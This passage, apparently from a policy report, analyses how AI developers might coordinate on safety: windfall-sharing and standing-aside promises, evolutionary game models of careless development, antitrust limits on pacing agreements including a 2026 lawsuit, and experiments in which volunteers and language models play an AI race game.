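The clause in its 2019 form would do little of this, because the money goes to the public and not to the rival. In Tan's example, giving a tenth of the prize to the public raises the point of deployment from 10 to about 11, while giving it to the rival raises the point to 12.5, because this increases the loser's payoff as well as reducing the winner's. Raising the point to 60 requires giving the rival about 42 per cent of the prize, or about 31 per cent if the agreement is combined with Tan's bond of 50. A prize-sharing agreement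 that could slow a race would therefore look more like a partnership between competitors than a donation to the public.

It is also doubtful whether companies would pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law allows directors to sign, because courts judge a decision by what it was expected to cost at the time. They compare the clause to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of the $5 trillion profit, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million in today's terms, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

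That low cost depends on signing early. A company that put its chance of such profits at 50 per cent would expect to pay about $32 billion, even if those profits were just as far off. Its directors would find the promise harder to justify, and once the payments fell due, the company would have a strong reason to try to avoid them. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and accept that the clause alone probably can't stop a company from deliberately breaking its word.

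### A promise to stand aside

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. Keeping that promise would mean giving up its own chance of being first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements.

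Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why a company that is behind might want to promise to stand aside and then want to break that promise. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the follower expects a payoff of 0.3. If the leader knew that the follower would stand aside, it could take every precaution, and the follower would expect 0.5. But once the leader has slowed down to be fully safe, the follower can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7 and expect a payoff of almost 0.7, so a leader that foresees this won't slow down.

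A payment could close the gap. If the leader gave the follower a little over 0.2 for standing aside, the follower would have more than 0.7 and the leader almost 0.8. Both would do better than in the race, where they expect 0.3 and 0.6. Because the charter offers the assisting company nothing definite in return, the promise to assist is hardest to keep when it matters.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival also leaves OpenAI to judge whether that rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. Since none of the leading developers has kept its lead for long, each could claim that the others ought to assist it. A promise would be much more credible if an outside referee decided when it applied and the company that stood aside received an agreed share of the gains.

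### Charging for deals that speed up the race

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes an independent body that would arrange deals to share computing power or data. The body would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, to offset the earlier deployment that joint projects can bring. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for charging people for the harm they do to others.

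Suppose safety researchers learn at the rate used earlier, so that four years of work leave a 14 per cent chance of failure. A deal that brings deployment forward by six months raises that chance to about 17 per cent. If a disaster would do 1,000 in damage, the deal adds about 38 to the expected damage, so the fee is 38. If the deal is worth 50 to the two developers together and they split the value and the fee equally, each pays 19 and comes out 6 ahead.

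Developers could save the fee by dealing with each other directly. The proposal relies partly on this being difficult, since they would have to find out what each could offer, draw up contracts and check compliance without revealing secrets. The matchmaker would also exclude anyone it caught going around it. In the example, a developer that would otherwise make one deal a round saves 19 now by cheating and loses 6 in every later round. It stays honest only if it values the next round at least 76% as much as the current one. The paper claims that large developers would easily meet this condition, but that is true only when the fee is small compared with the gain. Two developers that had already learned to work together might also continue without the matchmaker, in which case they would lose little by being excluded.

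The scheme raises less money when the danger is greater. If a disaster would cost 2,000, the fee rises to about 77, which is more than the deal is worth, so the developers call it off. That is the right result for that deal, but it leaves the research fund empty. The fund also gets nothing from developers that race separately, because they never pay the fee.

The fund can also make matters worse. If too much of the research it pays for improves capabilities, extra deals speed up the race more than they improve safety, and enlarging the fund doesn't help. The paper proposes measuring how closely each project's results track general capability and not funding those above a limit, but notes that some overlap may be unavoidable. It therefore treats finding suitable projects as a harder early problem than finding money. The fee is also difficult to set because there is no agreed estimate of what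 a disaster would cost or how much a deal would hasten it.

### How careless development spreads

In the models so far, each developer calculates its best choice. Companies also copy competitors that seem to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which strategies spread through such copying. It uses evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain how behaviour spreads through a population.

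1. Pairs of developers race to complete a fixed number of steps and win a large prize. Those that finish together share it.
2. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1.
3. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability r.
4. Developers compare their average payoff per round and tend to copy whoever earns more. They occasionally try another strategy at random.

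A developer copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 0.1 and the other earns 10 more, the developer copies it 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, and two safe developers competing for it earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but each loses everything with probability r, so each expects s(1 − r). Developers are therefore better off all safe than all unsafe when r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and expects 2s(1 − r), while the safe one gets nothing. If half the population is safe, a safe developer averages 1/2 and an unsafe one 3s(1 − r)/2, so safe development tends to take over only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

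With s at 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers become safe without outside help. Between the limits, they would all be better off safe, but careless development spreads, so Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Below 33 per cent, in what they call the innovation zone, developers do best if everyone skips precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same limits and concludes that only the dilemma zone needs regulation.

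That conclusion is unreliable for AI, because the model includes only the effects on developers. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the developers share the damage from a disaster, but they didn't include damage to the public. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth four times the prize, careless development would do more harm than good once r passed about 7 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. Much of the innovation zone would then need regulation.

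The length of the race also matters. Some developers in the model start out safe, then copy what their rival did in the previous round. In a short race, this strategy doesn't widen the range in which safety spreads, because the unsafe developer collects the prize before retaliation does it much harm. When the prize is far off and everyday earnings matter more, safe strategies do much better, and the chance of being found out counts for more than speed. In either case, adding competitors widens the dilemma zone, because a larger group is more likely to include someone careless.

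### When penalties and rewards work

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. Doing so also slows the safe developer.

In the dilemma zone, these penalties reduce careless development, especially when they slow the punisher a little and the offender a lot. They can help even when both lose the same amount of speed, whereas in most models of cooperation punishment works only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. This is because speed is so valuable in a short race that any cut in an unsafe developer's lead matters. In the innovation zone, penalties that slow the punisher a little and the offender a lot suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers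 as a group.

Safe developers can also help each other move faster. A developer that gives help always does worse than a safe one that accepts help and gives none, so helpers stay rare. But helpers can displace unsafe developers before they are themselves displaced by safe developers who give no help. Suppose s is 1.5, and helping lowers a developer's speed by 1.5 units and raises its partner's by 3. Helpers then have the advantage over unsafe developers once r passes 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for safe developers who don't help.

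Han and colleagues recommend penalties when the danger of a technology is clearly high, as with new aircraft, and rewards when nobody knows how dangerous it is, because rewards do no damage in the innovation zone. This advice depends on which mistake one fears more. If too much caution only delays a product but too much haste causes a disaster, uncertainty is a reason to accept some overregulation. Rewarding developers with extra speed also brings the dangerous technology sooner.

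### Pledges that bind only those who sign

A regulator that doesn't know which zone it is in could let developers choose whether to commit to precautions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a race in which two developers can pledge beforehand to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. A developer that then breaks it is punished by its partner or by an outside institution, but either developer may refuse to sign and take risks openly without punishment.

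When risk is low, developers that openly refuse to pledge come to dominate, so penalties don't suppress useful innovation. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers sign the pledge, keep it and punish partners that break it. They do better than refusers because they take precautions only with other signatories and race against refusers, who therefore gain no advantage over them. When s is 1.5, pledges lead to less careless development than penalties alone in much of the dilemma zone. If punishment is weak, some developers sign the pledge and break it.

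This is a good argument for penalties that developers accept in advance, but it relies on careful developers threatening to become careless whenever a rival refuses to sign. If a careless race endangers the public, carrying out that threat harms people who had no part in the dispute. Refusal is also a genuine option only if it is harmless, and it isn't when a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe. The model also covers only pledges between two developers.

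Han and colleagues think ordinary contracts could enforce such pledges and would need fewer new legal mechanisms than a windfall clause. Competition law may limit what rivals can put in those contracts. The developers in all these models are simulated, and experiments with people are a separate test.

### Two industries that policed themselves

The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979. American chemical companies adopted their own scheme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Askell and colleagues suggested that the nuclear scheme may have been more successful than the chemical one because a government regulator backed it.

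The institute inspects plants and compares their performance. A plant that does badly may pay more for insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close it. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of the institute, that it had pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, with little success. After the shutdown, the institute's criticism helped force out senior managers. The institute knew about the problem first, but the owner took its warnings far more seriously once the regulator had acted.

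Responsible Care at first had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored its codes. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. This is expected if some companies joined for their reputation and changed little, like the developers in Han's model that sign a pledge and cheat.

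Two cases can't show that outside enforcement caused the different results, because the industries also differed in how much a careless company could gain. Most American nuclear plants then belonged to regional monopolies whose prices the state controlled, so a utility could take few customers from the others by neglecting safety. Chemical companies competed for sales, as AI developers do. An AI industry body would probably need stronger outside enforcement than the nuclear institute had, since its members would have more to gain by cheating.

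## Checking that the agreement is lawful

Rival developers that agree to delay their releases, check each other's compliance and punish cheating are doing what a cartel does. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to raise prices. Its members face the same collective action problem as developers in a safety agreement. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, aims to make cartels fail. A measure that produces cooperation in a theoretical model may therefore be illegal for the companies that would have to use it.

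In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both developers gained when the leader paid a close follower to stand aside. But *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) lists paying a competitor to delay a competing product among the agreements that European law treats as inherently harmful.

### How legal risk changes the game

A company can be put off cooperating even if it expects to win in court. In the stag hunt with a = 6, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 3, the trust threshold is 0.75. Suppose that developers who cooperate have a 10 per cent chance of losing an antitrust case, and that losing would reduce each one's payoff by 12. The expected loss of 1.2 lowers a to 4.8, which is less than c, so the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If losing the case would reduce the payoff by only 4, a would be 5.6 and the game would still be a stag hunt, but the threshold would rise to about 0.83.

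That factor of three is realistic because private plaintiffs who win US antitrust cases can normally collect three times their losses. Even so, Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work.

### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and judges use two main standards to identify them. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

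The law firm Holland & Knight applied these standards to pacing in 2026 and warned that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction, meaning an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the court decided that restricting production was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. By the same reasoning, AI companies would face legal trouble if they agreed to charge a minimum price to fund safety research, even if they sincerely meant to spend the money on it.

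Developers could argue against using the per se rule. Felstead points out that judges may decline to use it for an unfamiliar type of arrangement, or in an industry whose product can't exist unless competitors cooperate, such as sports, where teams have to agree on the rules of the game. Developers could fairly say that pacing is unfamiliar, but the second argument is weaker for them because they already sell models without any agreement on pace.

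The Sherman Act also requires an agreement. A developer that slows down alone, hoping its rivals will notice and do the same, hasn't made one, and courts have refused to treat tacit coordination by itself as a violation. Unspoken cooperation is therefore legally safer than a signed promise, and the repeated games described earlier don't need a contract. But without one, developers are more likely to misread each other.

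### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives some protection to competitors that do research together. Courts must judge a contract for a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, they can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the stag hunt above, that would reduce the cost of losing a lawsuit from 12 to 4.

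The Act covers experiments, the testing of prototypes and the exchange of research information, so a shared tool for finding faults in models would probably qualify. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. A promise to withhold models that fail the shared tests would probably not qualify. Felstead notes that developers who work together informally may not qualify either, because the Act's guarantee of the rule of reason applies to people making or performing a contract.

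The reason for drawing the line here is economic. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, says that companies usually can't capture the full value of basic discoveries, so they have too little reason to pay for them alone. Joint research can correct this without limiting competition between finished products. An agreement on pace does limit that competition, because the date and quality of the next model are part of what customers pay for.

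### The European exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It applies to American companies if their conduct affects trade in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. An informal understanding can count as an agreement, and companies can break the law by making an agreement even if they never carry it out.

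If an agreement restricts competition "by object", the Commission doesn't have to prove that it had harmful effects. Limits on output fall into this category. But the companies can still seek an exemption if they prove that their agreement meets four conditions. A joint promise to test every model for three months would have to meet them as follows.

1. **It improves products or technical progress.** The companies would need evidence, such as the number of serious faults that the extra tests catch.
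2. **Customers get a fair share of the benefit.** More reliable models would count. A smaller chance of a disaster that harms strangers would be much harder to credit, and Hua and Belfield say the benefits have to arise in the market where competition was restricted.
3. **The restriction is indispensable.** The companies would have to show that they couldn't get the same result by acting alone or by agreeing to something milder.
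4. **Enough competition survives.** The agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The collective action problem could help meet the third condition, because it explains why companies might not run the tests alone. Records showing that developers cut their testing when rivals were about to launch would be good evidence of this. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because an agreement that covers every frontier developer does most to protect the public from a reckless one but leaves customers with no frontier developer outside the agreement to buy from.

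The exemption lets companies defend an agreement that an American court might condemn without considering its benefits. The difference may be small in practice. Hua and Belfield think it would be hard to get an exemption for a rule that stops companies from releasing products altogether.

### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would lower it | What would raise it |
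|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low | Publishing the results, or a contract notified under the 1993 Act | Including release dates, prices or computing plans |
| Common test standards | Low to moderate | Voluntary use, open drafting and fair access for newcomers | A ban on releasing models that fail, or tests that only large companies can afford |
| Matching public pledges | Moderate | Records showing that each company decided alone | Private talks beforehand, or pledges that depend on rivals' pledges |
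| Agreed release delays | High | A short delay after a model fails an independent test | A fixed delay for every model, whatever the tests find |
| Agreed limits on capability | Highest | A narrow limit with an end date, tied to a documented danger | An open-ended limit chosen by the leading companies |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025. They used only public models, which kept the legal risk low but made the exercise less useful for catching problems before release. Joint work on unreleased models could reveal a competitor's plans.

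It is harder to tell whether public pledges are lawful, because that depends on how the companies arrived at them. European law lets companies adapt to what they see competitors doing. But in a 2016 investigation of container shipping lines, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that announcing future price increases could break the law, although it had no evidence of direct contact between the companies. Hua and Belfield therefore advise that a developer that promises to assist a leading rival should not persuade competitors to make the same promise.

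This advice conflicts with the game theory. In a stag hunt, a developer helps most by saying it will slow down if its rivals do, as Hassabis and Amodei both indicated at Davos. A pledge that doesn't depend on what rivals do is legally safer, but the developer risks falling behind if nobody follows.

The legal risk of a release delay depends on who triggers it. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that all developers pause work on similar models after one model shows dangerous capabilities. If the developers signed a contract with each other to do this, there would be a considerable risk that a court would condemn it per se. If each signed separately with the same independent auditor, they would have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one developer's failed test would still halt another's work, which could look like a coordinated limit on output.

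Limits on capability come last because they restrict what customers can ever buy, as well as when they can buy it. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's proposal could lead to limits on computing power for training, training methods, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each would raise its own antitrust questions.

Checking compliance carries a risk too, because the computing records that would verify a cap on training also reveal one of a developer's main costs and perhaps its plans. Hua and Belfield recommend giving such records to a third party, which would share only combined, anonymous figures. But a developer couldn't tell from those figures which rival broke its promise. The short compliance notice suggested earlier would reveal much less than the records, but it wouldn't make an unlawful commitment lawful.

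### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

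The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for pacing and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They trace it to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

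They accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down for safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or seeking an antitrust exemption. On their account, Anthropic's six-week training delay in November would be lawful if the company decided on it alone.

The public statements are fairly weak evidence of a conspiracy. An executive who endorses an essay hasn't necessarily promised to train models more slowly, and the July statement was addressed to governments. Private messages about training schedules would be much stronger evidence. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

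Press reports from the days after the filing describe the allegations but no ruling. They don't show where the case stood by December 2026 or whether a judge had allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

### Who gains and who loses from restraint

Customers lose out when they have to wait for a better model that might have helped them write software or diagnose an illness. If competitors can avoid the law by mentioning safety, companies in other industries will try the same excuse, and judges will have to decide which dangers are genuine.

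The invented market shows why a safety agreement can look like a cartel. Each developer expects 50 if both test and 35 if neither does, so an agreement to test is worth 30 to them together. Suppose the three-month wait leaves their customers 15 worse off. A court that considered only the market would see two rivals who gained 30 by agreeing to keep customers waiting. But the tests also prevent harm to strangers worth 10 per model, or 20 in total, so customers and strangers together are 5 better off.

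The source of the developers' gain helps to distinguish the two cases. Here the developers gain by avoiding accidents. If they gained by charging higher prices or selling old models for longer, the customers would have a much better case.

Restraint could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, calling the proposed arrangement a "club" whose members wrote the rules before inviting anyone else. China has its own reasons to object, since Amodei also wanted to widen the American lead, but a newcomer in any country could make the same complaint. The current leaders may stay ahead if the limit also binds newcomers, whereas others can catch up if only the leaders slow down.

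The plaintiffs argue that competition allows for responsibility and genuine progress. That is a reasonable argument about faults that customers notice and pay to avoid, but a poor one about harm to third parties. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety, so he and the companies disagree less about the danger than about who should set the limits. The danger to third parties is a good reason to restrain competition, but it supports a public rule more strongly than it supports letting companies that profit from a delay decide how long it should last.

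### Ways round the obstacle

Each developer can invite outside evaluators without anyone's permission, since this requires no coordination with competitors. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second very differently, but it gives up the mutual promise that makes slowing down worthwhile in a stag hunt. Careful wording in the research agreement wouldn't help companies that had also privately agreed to slow down.

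To exchange that promise more safely, they would need help from the government.

| Route | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Private lawsuits and later changes of policy |
| Business review letter | A request from the companies and a favourable reply from the Justice Department | Private lawsuits and later action by the department |
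| Narrow waiver | Protection from private lawsuits, which the agencies can't grant by issuing guidance | Conduct outside its terms |
| New legislation | A majority in Congress for a specific exemption | Foreign competition law |
| Regulation that binds every developer | A legislature, or a regulator with the necessary powers | Developers beyond its reach |

Guidance would be the quickest option. The two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The old guidelines included a safe zone for groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market, which would have been of little use to the leading AI companies. New guidelines could say that the agencies will judge joint safety work under the rule of reason. A business review letter is more specific, but the Justice Department may decline to say what it would do, which would leave the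 companies more worried than before. Neither would have prevented the September lawsuit, because customers brought it.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving others confidence in its safety work. That may be true of steps the company takes alone, but companies may still need an exemption to make a binding agreement on pace. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the President has approved to help provide for national defence. Using it for pacing would require a President who wanted companies to slow down and considered this a defence matter.

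Congress could write a clearer exemption. A 2015 law already allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance on the risks of frontier models. The draft would make it safer to warn a rival about a dangerous capability, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement to pause. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 Act to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Any exemption would face strong opposition, including from Senator Josh Hawley, who told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to give the companies one.

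Regulation that binds everyone avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that pauses to comply with the law hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. It also covers developers that would never have signed an agreement. Companies would not have the same protection if the government only encouraged them to arrange a pause themselves.

Developers that sell worldwide would still have to consider other countries' laws. An American exemption wouldn't stop the European Commission from investigating an agreement that delayed model releases in Europe, so the companies might need the Commission's approval too.

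## Testing the levers on people, language models and simulated crises

Nobody can run the same race between AI developers twice, once with inspectors and once without. Researchers have instead paid volunteers to race each other in a game, had language models play the same game, and asked experts to act out a crisis. They did not observe a real developer in any of these studies, but some of the results are hard to reconcile with the theory behind the levers.

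### A race between paid volunteers

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. For the experiment, they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Those who finished earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how they did.

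1. Two players each act for a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.
2. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in that round, whatever the rival does.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a 20 per cent chance that it ends, so the average race has nine rounds.
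4. The company with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2. Companies that tie share the prize.
5. A winner, including one that tied, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of its choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

With the maximum risk at 60 per cent, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A setback never harmed the rival, and a player that lost the race faced no risk. Before each choice, players could see their rival's previous choice, points and progress.

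Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so.

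The researchers added the 10 per cent level after seeing that people weren't behaving as the model predicted. At that level people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. (A caption in the paper reverses this result, but the table of averages is clear.) The difference was statistically significant in a simple test, but the groups were not alike. The researchers tested the three levels on different dates, and 69 per cent of the low-risk group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the middle group and 43 per cent of the high-risk group. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

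### Why a larger risk may have made so little difference

Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent should have mattered a great deal to two players who always chose Unsafe, because it cut the points each could expect from about 27 to 7. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 each.

But players could win without choosing Unsafe every round. Suppose a player in a nine-round race chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe. The player wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, with only a ninth of the maximum risk of a setback. Raising that maximum from 60 to 90 per cent lowers the player's expected payoff from about 103 points to 99, a loss of only 4 points from a gain of more than 40.

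Players may not have made this calculation, and a rival would often have responded. Still, the calculation suggests that the prize for a narrow lead could have far outweighed the change in risk. If so, we can learn little from the result about whether people respond to danger when a small lead is worth less.

It also doesn't show that liability would fail. A 60 per cent chance of losing everything is already severe. A law that made developers pay for harm that currently costs them almost nothing would be more like raising that chance from 10 to 60 per cent, which did seem to make people somewhat more careful.

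### What people responded to instead

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han ran an exploratory search for other patterns in the data. Researchers who try enough comparisons will find some that look convincing by chance, so a pattern found this way needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals' choices. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, roughly the difference between a 46 per cent chance and a 67 per cent chance. In the statistical model specified in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The link is still believable, because experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also find that many people reciprocate.

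The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but not in another (p = 0.113) or in the model specified in advance (p = 0.064). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were ahead took more risks. This is partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead. The researchers attribute the behaviour of trailing players to a fear of falling behind, but they inferred that fear from the players' choices and did not measure it.

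### Which levers these results favour

If developers copy careless rivals, the first lapse is especially harmful, so measures that prevent it or stop others from imitating it become more valuable. Examples include quick reports that a rival is still testing, and agreed penalties that punish the offender without requiring anyone else to abandon their own tests.

If falling behind makes developers careless, reducing what they stand to lose would do more than warning them about the danger. A trailing developer may already know about the danger and be more worried about losing. Customers' promises to wait or a share of the winner's gains, for example, could reduce its exposure.

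The first of these inferences has better support than the second, but the experiment tested neither lever. Every participant competed against one rival for a prize that went entirely to the winner, and there was no comparison group with a smaller prize or no rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* therefore goes beyond its data when it recommends reducing competitive pressure. A simple test would be to split the prize. If the winner took 55 points and the loser 45, a single Unsafe choice against a careful rival would no longer be worthwhile when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. The paper leaves transparency, monitoring, commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments.

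### Language models in the same race

Experiments with language models are quick and cheap, so researchers may be tempted to use models in place of human negotiators. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with the volunteers in the same game. The team included Fernández Domingos and Han.

In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five models with published figures. Its top row is the main prediction of an evolutionary model of the game, and the figures for people leave out the first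 round.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

If an analyst used a language model to test whether a harsher penalty would make developers more careful, the answer would depend on the model. With Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, the penalty would look like a complete success, because that model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. With the Gemini models, the penalty would appear to help a little, and with GPT-5-nano it would appear to do nothing.

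Choosing the model whose average is closest to people's wouldn't solve this. GPT-5.4-nano's average came within 2 percentage points of theirs, but it responded much less to its rival. In a separate statistical model that Pham and colleagues built to predict each population's choices, the rival's previous choice supplied 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, at 51 per cent, but it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

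Individual models also played more uniformly than people did. A computer program sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. An agreement has to survive the least cooperative company that could break it, and a simulation of near-identical players may never include a player like that.

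Telling each model to play a different character makes choices more varied, but much of that variety comes from the instruction. Moving from the most cautious character to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no connection with how they played. An analyst who tells a model to act as a cautious chief executive will probably see cautious choices, but will learn little from them about how real cautious chief executives behave.

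A model may also make sensible-looking choices without following the game. Pham and colleagues gave 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which is older and smaller than the seven main models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. Nobody gave the main models this test, and they may do better, but it would be sensible to test them before relying on such a simulation.

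The researchers also ran races between three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily with the number of companies. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, so these results can't settle whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

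For now, language models are more useful for finding faults in an experiment than for replacing its participants. They can reveal an ambiguous instruction or a loophole in a rule before anyone pays volunteers.

### Models' choices across different games

The race used a single set of payoffs, while *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios covering six types of game. One scenario presented a dispute over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Each model in effect played against a copy of itself. The models reached the best combined outcome in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, 57 per cent of stag hunts and 77 per cent of games of chicken.

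These averages roughly fit the theory, since cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but individual models often don't. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome in 98 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 70 per cent of stag hunts, while Gemini 3 Flash reached it in 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 85 per cent of stag hunts. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time, so much of the cooperation came from how the researchers described the situation.

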